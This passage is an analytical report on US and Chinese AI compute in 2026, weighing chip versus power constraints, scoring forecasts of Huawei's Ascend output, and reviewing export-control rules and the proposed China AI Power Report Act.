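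CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) argues that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tightest one in 2026. Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025. By early 2026, OpenAI executives were saying their constraint had moved from power to chips. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, also said the bottleneck was his company's wafer supply, not power.

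Wei's company, TSMC, benefits when customers think its wafers are scarce, and CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. The shortage's effects on buyers are better evidence. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million because packaging capacity was short.

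CNAS also notes that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although newer chips normally push rents down. A rented chip comes with power, so a shortage of either chips or power can raise its price. But the H100 does less with each watt than newer chips, so an operator with limited power and a ready supply of new chips would replace its H100s, and their value would fall. The high rents therefore suggest that operators could not get enough new chips. Consistent with this, Meta is keeping some older data centres open longer because it cannot buy new servers fast enough.

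In late 2026, Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* still describes the speed of building electricity infrastructure as America's main constraint. It cites the IEA's estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, and an engineer who notes that the United States imports many of its transformers, some of them from China. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that the country cannot keep its AI lead if an "electron gap" with China persists. OpenAI gave this warning while urging the government to speed up power construction, so it is weaker evidence than what its executives said about their own purchases.

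Nvidia tells data-centre designers that "site power is constrained", even though it has an interest in selling them more chips. It offers software and a cooling design that it says can fit up to 40 percent more AI chips within the same power limit. This is good evidence that power limits individual sites, but weaker evidence about whether it limits the country as a whole.

Both sides can be right about whether chips or power is the limit, because chips and power are not always in the same place. Suppose one company has 100,000 chips and power for 60,000, and another has 60,000 chips and power for 100,000. Unless they trade, only 120,000 chips run, but a formula based on national totals would count all 160,000. If interviewed, the first company would say its problem was power, and the second would say chips.

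The evidence for 2026 suggests that chips limited the United States as a whole more than electricity did. If electricity had been the tighter limit, new chips should have gone increasingly to other countries with spare power. Instead, the American share of new compute in early 2026 was higher than its share of all compute acquired since 2022. This evidence is only suggestive, because political preferences and existing contracts may have kept some chips in the country despite poor access to power.

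The main constraint could change again soon. Wei expects TSMC's supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. If both are right, memory will limit chip output for longer than logic will. The two constraints are also hard to separate because, according to CNAS, a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Worries about power in 2024 may therefore be partly responsible for a chip shortage in 2026.

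### A ceiling or a cost?

US electricity supply looks less like a fixed limit if companies can pay more to generate power on site. A B300 running at full power, including its share of the system and building, uses about 21 megawatt-hours a year. That electricity costs about $1,300 at $60 per megawatt-hour and about $4,200 at $200, the middle of the IEA's range for on-site gas power. The difference is about $2,900 a year, or $14,700 over five years.

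That is more than a third of the chip's price, but leaving the chip idle for two years while waiting for a cheap grid connection would cost more. A $40,000 chip with a useful life of five years loses about $8,000 of its value each year whether or not it runs, or about $16,000 over the wait. A company would therefore do better to pay for five years of expensive on-site power. This calculation ignores lost revenue, which would strengthen the case for on-site power, and the possibility of delaying the chip purchase, which would weaken it.

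Operators can also reduce the power each chip uses. Nvidia's chips have a setting that trades some speed for better performance per watt, and its software moves unused power from one rack to another. In a vendor's best case, operators could run 40 percent more chips on the same power. That requires a building designed for warmer cooling water, and training allows smaller power savings than running finished models does. If every site could achieve the best case, the 14.2 gigawatts for Nvidia's 2026 output could support about 8.3 million chips instead of 5.9 million, each running somewhat slower.

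Gas turbines are sold out for about five years, so a company that pays more for one mostly takes it from another buyer. This puts a soft limit on how much power the United States can add in any one year. Over five or ten years, higher prices should bring more turbines, solar panels, batteries and transmission lines, unless permitting stops them. The case for treating power as a cost rather than a fixed limit is therefore strong for the 2030s but weaker for 2027.

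### Long-range scenarios

Bernstein produced the best-known forecast of Chinese parity. AllMind AI's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, which summarises an Investing.com article, reports that the forecast starts from about 35 zettaflops of AI compute in the United States and 5 in China. (A zettaflop is a million petaflops.) If these are 8-bit figures, they equal about 18 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, reasonably close to other analysts' estimates of the stocks at the end of 2025.

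In one scenario, China matches American compute by 2035, with nearly $1 trillion of spending on AI data centres. In an "aggressive, power-constrained" scenario, it has more than three times as much compute as the US. Chinese chips are about 25 percent as power-efficient as American ones today, and AllMind AI says this could rise above 50 percent by 2035.

If power limits both countries, their compute depends only on how much power each devotes to AI and how efficient its chips are. China would then need the following amounts of AI power, as multiples of the American amount:

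| Efficiency of Chinese chips, relative to American | To match US compute | To have three times US compute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 12 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |

Doubling efficiency halves the power China needs, but because the gap is sevenfold, China would still have to increase its AI power three and a half times as fast as the United States to reach parity. This assumes that today's stock is 25 percent as efficient. If both scenarios assume the same efficiency in 2035, the difference between parity and a threefold lead comes entirely from the limit on American power. The threefold result is therefore mainly a forecast that the United States will fail to build power for a decade, despite very strong reasons to do so.

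It also assumes that China can fill all that capacity with chips. Bernstein expects China's capacity for advanced logic to rise from 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 430,000 in 2030, according to Yicai Global. SemiAnalysis forecast 80,000 a month at SMIC in 2027. If a fifth of Bernstein's 430,000 went to chips like the Ascend 950, China could make about 21 million of them a year at the yields used earlier. These would provide about 10 million H100-equivalents and need 37 gigawatts, which China can probably supply. It would be harder for China to get the 80 million or more HBM stacks needed each year and the chipmaking machines to equip the new factories.

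Bernstein's own spending forecast makes parity look difficult. Bernstein expects China's annual AI investment to grow from $81 billion in 2025 to $547 billion in 2030, which would be 29 percent of American investment. If both countries kept the same growth rates, China would be spending about 54 percent as much as the US in 2035. To add as much compute as the US that year, China would have to get nearly twice as much compute per dollar. The 950DT now offers less than a third as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300. Cheaper buildings and electricity would help, but chips are usually the larger expense.

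Elon Musk has made a similar prediction with fewer numbers. According to Yew and Wen, he expects China to "far exceed the rest of the world" in compute, partly because its electricity supply is larger and growing faster. China plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, but under the formula this would add no compute unless chip production also grew.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* reaches the opposite conclusion for the years to 2028. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States in AI, despite what it calls a big infrastructure advantage, because American controls keep Chinese companies from getting TSMC's advanced chips. Relative power efficiency matters little to that argument, since China lacks the chips to use its power. The conclusion fits the production estimates through 2028 and doesn't rule out Bernstein's parity scenario, which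 gives China seven more years to solve its manufacturing problems.

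## Government estimates and how forecasts have fared

US officials can draw on intelligence that outside analysts lack, but they have said little publicly about how many AI chips China makes. Two of their estimates became well known. In June 2025, the Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 chips that year. By December, White House officials reportedly estimated that it could make "a few million" in 2026.

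### Two official estimates, six months apart

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of export controls, gave the first estimate to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 12 June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) describes him as responding to lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground. An agency report, *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, quotes him as saying that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000" and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. He added that China was catching up quickly and that Americans should not take comfort from the number. The Wire China attributes the same figure to his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in testimony that month. Kessler called it "our assessment", so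 it was probably the department's figure and not a personal guess.

The December estimate is less well documented because it became public through a Bloomberg story that relied on an unnamed source. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted the story in a letter to Lutnick. Before the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, it considered estimates that Huawei's capacity for the Ascend 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* contrasts this figure with earlier forecasts of a few hundred thousand for 2025.

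The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, disputed the estimate and asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. He argued that China could now obtain the 910C only by making it domestically, which it might not manage at scale, "or even at all". The administration had published no method for either number. New intelligence, a different definition or a different author could each explain a jump of at least tenfold in six months, but outsiders cannot tell which did.

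### A scorecard

The table compares these estimates and several others with Epoch AI's 2026 figures. "A few million" is interpreted as 2 to 3 million. A ratio of 1 in the last column means the forecast matched the later estimate.

| Forecast | Author | Date | Unit | Later estimate | Forecast ÷ later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: at most 200,000 | Kessler, Commerce Department | June 2025 | Ascend chips, capacity | 800,000 | 0.25 or less |
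| 2025: 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Ascend chips made | 800,000 | 1.01 |
| 2025: 1 million | Nvidia, report to the US government | 2025 | Huawei AI chips sold | 800,000 | 1.25 |
| 2025: 400,000 | McGuire, median case | December 2025 | Ascend chips made | 800,000 | 0.5 |
| 2026: under 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Ascend chips made | 1.5 million | under 0.54 |
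| 2026: 600,000 | Huawei's reported plan | 2025 | Ascend 910C chips | 430,000 | 1.4 |
| 2026: "a few million" | White House officials, as reported | December 2025 | Ascend 910C chips, capacity | 430,000 | 5 to 7 |
| 2026: 1 million | McGuire, median case | December 2025 | Ascend chips made | 1.5 million | 0.67 |
| 2026: 2 million | McGuire, high case | December 2025 | Ascend chips made | 1.5 million | 1.33 |

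The two official estimates have the largest errors, one too high and the other too low. Nvidia's figure comes from a report, reviewed by The Wire China, that it gave the government while lobbying for permission to sell to China. Nvidia had an obvious interest in a high number, but its 2025 forecast was much closer than the Commerce Department's.

Epoch AI's figures are themselves estimates, and they are not fully independent of the forecasts. Nvidia did no new modelling for its report but cited SemiAnalysis, CSIS, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and others, and Epoch AI also uses outside analysts' estimates of Huawei's volumes. The near-perfect score for Patel and colleagues in 2025 may therefore partly reflect shared sources. The large errors depend less on Epoch AI's exact figures. If Huawei made 600,000 chips in 2025, for example, Kessler's ceiling was still only a third of the total.

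The 2026 scores are provisional because half of Epoch AI's total is still a production target for Huawei's Ascend 950PR. If Huawei makes only 500,000 of those chips, the total falls to 1.25 million and McGuire's median case looks considerably more accurate.

The White House estimate also looks less extreme when measured in compute. Counting only 910Cs exaggerates the error, because Huawei moved much of its 2026 production to the 950. Two to three million 910Cs would be about 1.6 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects 880,000 from all of Huawei's chips, so the White House estimate was about two to three times Epoch's figure. Even if officials had been right, Huawei would have produced only 7 to 10 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

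### Why the forecasts missed

Moolenaar's letter says that TSMC made "nearly three million chips" for Huawei's front company, and The Wire China's account of Nvidia's report describes a stockpile of 2 to 3 million AI chips. These were dies, enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs. The mistake appears on both sides of the policy argument, since Moolenaar used the number to show that Huawei depended on Taiwan and Nvidia used it to show that Huawei was a formidable rival.

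Nvidia's report said that the stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity together gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". But the stockpile was small by global standards. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chip policy, told The Wire China that the United States will have produced the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs between January 2025 and the end of 2026. Two to three million chips would be 3 to 5 percent of that. Heim also asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself.

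Ignoring a stockpile leads to the opposite error, an estimate that is too low, and this may explain Kessler's figure of 200,000. If he meant to leave out chips made with stockpiled TSMC dies, the figure could have been about right. But his quoted words do not mention that exclusion, and lawmakers who wanted to know how many chips Chinese companies would get that year heard a figure that was probably about a quarter of the true number.

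**Capacity and output.** Both official estimates were reportedly of capacity, which depends heavily on where in the production chain an analyst stops counting. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Their 2026 capacity figure of 60,000 wafers a month shows how quickly such a number shrinks:

| Where the count stops | Result for 2026 |
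|---|---|
| All 910C dies on SMIC's advanced wafers, at 80 per wafer | 58 million dies |
| Working dies, at the 18 percent yield used earlier | 10 million dies |
| Chips those dies could supply, at two per chip | 5.2 million chips |
| 910Cs that Epoch AI expects, given the available memory | 430,000 chips |

An official who stopped at the third row and allowed for some other customers would get "a few million". There is no public evidence that the White House reached its estimate this way, but a reasonable estimate of logic capacity could have led to it.

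The scorecard's figure of 600,000 was Huawei's reported production target for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compared it with the White House estimate, which was several times larger. A company's target is useful as a rough upper limit because factories more often fall short of their targets than far exceed them, but it is misleading when a later article reports it as actual production.

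Some forecasts have missed changes in which chips are made. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was too low mainly because it left out the 950PR. Nvidia's report erred in the other direction by projecting that SMIC would be making several million of the older Ascend 910B by 2027, while Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 already includes none.

### Who benefits from a high or a low number

Nearly everyone who publishes an estimate has a reason to want it high or low. A low figure makes export controls look effective, which suits the department that runs them. Kessler's hearing was about his bureau's budget and, according to Nimitz Tech (2025), covered understaffed enforcement and outdated computer systems. The warning that China was catching up quickly also supports a request for more money. A high figure supports the argument that withholding American chips only helps Huawei, an argument Nvidia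 made in its report and the White House reportedly accepted in December.

Outside experts are not neutral either. McGuire supports the controls, which he helped design as a government official. So does Gregory Allen, an expert on the controls who accused Nvidia of trying to "scare U.S. policymakers". Huawei has mixed incentives, since reporting large numbers attracts customers but may also bring new restrictions. Moolenaar writes in his letter that Huawei has been quick to promote the 910C as a real competitor to Nvidia's chips, but he cites a Reuters article in whose headline Huawei's chief executive says that the US exaggerates the company's achievements.

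A source's interests are a reason to check its figures, but they are a poor guide to accuracy. Nvidia's figure of 1 million was closer than Kessler's 200,000. Nvidia's weakest claim was its conclusion, because a million Ascends in 2025 would still have been less than a quarter of the 4.5 million chips Nvidia sold, and each was much less powerful.

### The China AI Power Report Act

Some members of Congress want the government to publish its estimates every year. FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025) argues that without a regular official assessment, policymakers have to decide on export controls with inadequate information. The two contradictory estimates of 2025 support that argument.

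Delegate James Moylan of Guam and two colleagues introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (H.R. 6275) in the U.S. House in November 2025. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced a Senate version with the same title (S. 5382) in August 2026. Both bills would require a report within 180 days of enactment and then annually for three years. The Commerce Department would prepare the report, jointly with the State Department under the Senate version.

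Each report would cover 16 subjects, including AI models, research funding and humanoid robots. Seven of them bear directly on chips and electricity:

| Item | What the report must cover in China | Private estimate it could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips (1) | Processing power, memory, power efficiency, die size, process node, cost and assumed yield of each design; number made last year and projected for the next | Huawei's 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 |
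| Logic factories (2) | Monthly capacity at each advanced process, the share used for AI chips, and yield at each factory | SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 |
| Memory factories (3) | Most advanced HBM generation, stack height, yield and monthly capacity | CXMT's overall HBM yield of about 25 percent |
| Chipmaking equipment (4) | Annual production and performance of each type of machine; origin of the machines and their foreign parts | Whether China can make advanced lithography machines before 2030 |
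| Compute and data centres (9) | Total AI compute; chips held by the five most capable organisations; location, energy capacity and compute of AI data centres | About 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025 |
| Remote access (14) | How far Chinese organisations use compute abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad |
| Diverted chips (15) | Quantities, routes and share of China's total compute | 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 |

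This well-chosen list covers almost every uncertain input in the production models and includes remote access, the channel on which private estimates differ most. The government could also do what private analysts cannot, such as using intercepted communications or requiring American equipment suppliers to share their records.

Much of the detail might stay secret, however. The main report would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. For chips, both versions require the public part to include the number made in the previous year, the projected number for the next year and the factories responsible. Yields, HBM capacity and total compute could go in the annex, so outsiders would get an official chip count without the inputs needed to check it. The Senate version makes even the public requirement subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods.

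The bills also repeat a problem from the scorecard. They require a count of "integrated circuits", but neither version defines the term. An agency that counted dies would therefore report twice as many 910Cs as one that counted finished chips. A one-sentence definition would fix this. The bills also require the processing power of each design, which helps because readers could combine it with the chip count to estimate total compute.

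### Which proposals measure both countries

Both versions of the China AI Power Report Act require more than an intelligence estimate of Chinese chip numbers. Under a clause headed "Reference Class", the report must present its Chinese statistics alongside production numbers and capabilities for the United States and its partners, where applicable.

The comparison would still be lopsided. The bills list dozens of measurements for China and none for the United States, and the phrase "where applicable" leaves the agencies a lot of discretion. The bills also require at least five years of trends for Chinese factories but not for American ones. Electricity gets the least attention. The report would cover the energy capacity of China's AI data centres, but the bills don't require data on generation, reserve margins or grid connections in either country. The report would therefore show how much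 power Chinese AI uses now, but not how much more either country could supply.

The reports would also differ from Marshall's idea of a net assessment, which diagnoses a problem without recommending a solution. Both versions call for the reports to assess whether export controls are effective and to recommend changes. The Commerce Department would be evaluating controls that it runs, with the chip count as part of the evidence. Neither version mentions the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, although it specialised in such comparisons.

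The China Advanced Technology Monitoring Act (H.R. 5287) would require a narrower annual report from the Defense Department. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the report would describe China's chipmaking capabilities, industrial policy, foreign partnerships and year-by-year progress, including in AI chips. It would also assess export controls and what Chinese dominance in chipmaking would mean for the United States. The report would not have to measure American capacity, so it would not be a net assessment. The public would get the unclassified part or a synopsis of it. The bill set a first deadline of 1 May 2026, which Congress would have to change if it passed the bill now.

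A third proposal would compare the two countries' AI systems but not their hardware production. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* describes a draft of the 2027 State Department appropriations bill that would require a report comparing Chinese and American AI systems, using independent public benchmarks of their ability to do research and improve themselves. Congress had already given the National Institute of Standards and Technology $10 million in 2026 to evaluate Chinese models and estimate the gap with American ones. Such comparisons would help show how much a lead in compute matters, though they cannot measure the size of that lead.

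### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress usually passes a reporting requirement by attaching it to the defence authorization bill, which it passes nearly every year. In June 2026 Moylan tried to attach one to the House defence bill through an amendment that closely follows H.R. 6275. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate version of the reporting bill was introduced two weeks later, and in late August AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action on it.

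The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated final text of the defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, says that the bill includes three bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines and that Congress is on track to pass it within days. The summary does not mention the China AI Power Report Act. This is only weak evidence that negotiators left the act out, because a reporting requirement attracts less attention than new export controls and the text has nine divisions, including the annual intelligence authorization.

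The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a semiconductor study in section 243. Judging by its title, the study concerns the Defense Department's own chip requirements, so it would cover American demand and not Chinese supply.

If Congress enacted the China AI Power Report Act this month, the first report would be due in June 2027. It would have to include the number of AI chips China's leading companies made in 2026, which would be the first official figure to check the 2026 forecasts against.

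## How the comparisons have shaped export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that Kessler runs, decides which AI chips American companies may sell to China. BIS has mostly set its rules by comparison with American chips, even though the arguments over those rules are mostly about what China can make for itself.

### The 2022 and 2023 thresholds

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later BIS began requiring licences for chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS could set these thresholds without estimating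 Chinese production. They closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the chips they replaced but slower links between chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) then dropped the condition on links and added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and lower limits applied to dense chips so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small ones. Nvidia's next Chinese product, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, just below 2,400, the lowest limit for a chip of its density.

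Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, which is why the H20 could be weak at arithmetic and still good at running models.

A fixed limit also becomes outdated as chips improve. The B300 now scores about 54,000, eleven times the 4,800 limit set in 2022, while Huawei's Ascend 950 scores 8,000. The limit therefore covers some American chips that are slower at arithmetic than the Ascend 950.

### The H20 and the B30A in 2025

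In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. It cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. The government was now comparing chips by bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed, and the H20 had high bandwidth.

Three months later the administration reversed the decision, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said he wanted Chinese developers to stay on American technology. His ranking compared the H20 only with Nvidia's other chips, not with the chips a Chinese company could otherwise buy. A month earlier, his department had estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips that year, which implied that most Chinese buyers had no domestic alternative.

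The administration next considered whether to allow sales to China of the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip with about half the performance of a B300. President Trump had suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell chip with performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. The B30A would have a TPP of about 27,000, more than twice that of Huawei's 910C. By November the administration had reportedly decided against allowing the sales.

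Production estimates bear most directly on the decision about B30A exports. In October 2025, IFP expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. Between 124,000 and 320,000 B30As would have matched that output. Under Epoch AI's later, higher estimate of Huawei's output, it would take between 460,000 and 760,000. Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s in China before the April restriction, so it could realistically have sold enough B30As to match Huawei's output under either estimate.

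### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The White House had reportedly been weighing an estimate that Huawei would make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Compared chip for chip, the H200 looked like a small concession, because its total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 is only a quarter higher than the 910C's and its memory bandwidth is 1.5 times as high. But the case for allowing the sales depended on Huawei being able to make that many 910Cs, and Epoch AI now expects it to make 430,000.

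The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Before then, BIS presumed that it would deny a licence for such a chip. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's specifications give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, so the limits again seem to have been based on an American product. The TPP limit is 2.6 times the Ascend 950's TPP.

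An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so a shipment directly from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial.

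The rule also limits quantity. The total processing performance of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to American users since the product's launch. IFP calculated that this could permit exports of about a million H200s. These would provide about a million H100-equivalents, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Because the cap depends on past American sales, it would not change with Huawei's output.

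BIS says the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That standard is so loose that, at the end of 2025, China could have multiplied its compute by eight without breaching it.

BIS seems to have wanted the sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

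### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can own or rent a chip in Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed ownership in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS said exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located.

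BIS presented this as a clarification. The requirement dated from November 2023, but in January 2025 the Biden administration had made it part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. Exporters had asked whether the older requirement still applied, and BIS said it did. Data centres acting in good faith could keep using chips they already had.

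Chinese companies could generally rent compute abroad legally until November. A rule BIS released that month requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks. The threshold is low enough to cover any cluster useful for training a large model, so the wide uncertainty about how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad hardly matters.

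The rule took effect on 19 November. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements open to challenge.

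A new estimate of rented compute does not seem to have prompted the remote access rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. It also says, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

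### Would American chips displace Huawei's?

Supporters of exports argue that Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies replace sales by Huawei. They say Huawei then earns less and gets less help from customers in improving its software, while Chinese developers keep writing for Nvidia's platform.

Selling American chips to China displaces Huawei's chips only if Huawei would otherwise sell more of them. In 2026 Huawei could sell every chip it made. Its memory supply limited how many it could make, and H200 sales do not reduce that supply. Most American chips sold to China that year would therefore have added to the country's compute without replacing Huawei chips.

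Even complete displacement would not have reduced China's compute that year. If a million H200s had replaced every Ascend, China would have gained a million H100-equivalents and lost 880,000. Without displacement, its stock at the end of 2025 would have been 2.8 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.8 million, and the American lead would have fallen from about 8 times to 5 times. The same million chips would have added less than 7 percent to the American stock.

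The case for displacement is stronger for later years. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If competition from Nvidia reduced that output by 10 percent, the loss would be 1.2 to 1.8 million, more than what the million H200s had added. But this would happen only if lost sales slowed Huawei's factories and suppliers, and the Chinese government can replace lost revenue with subsidies. Nobody has measured how strongly Huawei's investment responds to its sales of AI chips.

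Software is a more plausible route, because Huawei's platform needs demanding users to find its faults, and any team that can get Nvidia chips has less reason to try it. But leading Chinese labs still did most of their training on Nvidia chips in 2026, when almost no legal imports were arriving. The controls were supposed to end dependence on Nvidia's software but have not yet done so.

### Beijing's own limits on purchases

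China also decides how many American chips its companies buy. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to allow sales of the H20 to China again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it.

The same thing happened with the H200. By July 2026 Washington had licensed a broader group of buyers, but deliveries were negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Larger deliveries began in August, but Beijing left several hundred thousand chips waiting in Hong Kong.

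Beijing's refusal of chip imports during a shortage is some of the best evidence that displacement is a real threat, because a government that expected imports only to add to its compute would have little reason to refuse them. But Beijing may also have worried about security or wanted leverage in negotiations. And if it aimed to protect Huawei, the displacement strategy has a basic weakness, because it works only if China allows the imports.

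Opponents of exports were right that the January rule allowed about a million H200s, but Nvidia's reported sales in the following months correspond to only about 89,000, a tenth of Huawei's output in H100-equivalents. Sales were this low mostly for reasons outside Washington's control. The addition to China's supply would become large if Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong.

### What an exported chip costs American buyers

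IFP's second argument is that when memory or manufacturing capacity is short, each chip made for China takes the place of one for another customer. If Nvidia could make as many chips as anyone wanted, exports would not leave American customers with fewer chips.

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and one large logic die, while a B300 has 288 gigabytes and two such dies, made on a similar process. A million new H200s would therefore use about as much memory and silicon as 490,000 B300s, which would provide 1.1 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, depending on the number format. Other buyers would lose at least as much computing power as the million H100-equivalents China would gain.

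The scarcity argument is much stronger against selling newly made chips than against selling existing stock. According to IFP, Nvidia may have had in stock, in March 2026, nearly all the H200s it was permitted to sell to China, and selling those would not take memory or wafers from anyone. American customers could have bought them instead, and high rental prices for the older H100 suggest that some would have. But Nvidia was prepared to sell H200s in China for less than the American online price, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government, so it probably didn't have many American customers offering more for the same chips.

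The January rule reflects this argument. It mentions foundry capacity but not memory, though its ban on delaying American orders should cover delays caused by either. Enforcing the ban is harder, because BIS would have to know which orders Nvidia would have filled, and how soon, if it had not made the chips for China.

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, would have given American customers the chance to buy chips before a company could export them to China. The Senate included it in its version of that year's defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text in December. The certification in the January rule is a weaker substitute because it gives customers no right to claim the chips.

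### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Another objection is that controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry and supply that industry with customers. This is partly true, but controls on finished chips, memory and chipmaking machines need to be considered separately.

In 2026 the US relaxed its controls on finished chips, but China kept most of the chips out. Huawei's customers would have been short of Nvidia chips under either US policy, so the US restrictions were adding little to the incentive to build Ascend chips. China's effort also began before the 2022 rules, as Huawei's AI software dates from 2018.

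The objection has more support in the case of memory. CXMT earns more from ordinary memory, yet it planned to start making HBM3E despite poor yields, apparently because its customers were so short of it. Without the December 2024 controls, Chinese chip designers would probably still be buying from Samsung, and CXMT would have few customers for an inferior product.

The controls may well be bringing forward the date when China can make good HBM, but through at least 2028 they appear to cut China's memory imports by far more than they raise its own production. In the four weeks before the controls took full effect, Samsung shipped China enough HBM for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026.

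Controls on chipmaking machines work differently because they restrict the tools China needs to become self-sufficient in chips. They also create a market for Chinese equipment makers, but a factory cannot respond to higher demand for chips until it has those tools.

### The rolling technical threshold

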